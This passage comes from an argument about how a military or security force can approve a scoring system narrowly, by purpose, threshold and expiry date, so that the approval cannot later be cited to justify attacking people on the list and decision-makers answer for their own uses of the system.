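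The force can at least make approval harder to misuse by approving a system for one purpose, at one threshold and until a stated date: "Until 1 March, analysts may use the 500 highest scores to choose which files to open." A commander who wanted to attack the people on that list could not cite the approval, because the team would have tested a different claim. The team should also be free to report that no test result would make a proposed use acceptable. If it may only recommend a better threshold, others have already decided to use the system, and they should have to defend that decision under their own names.
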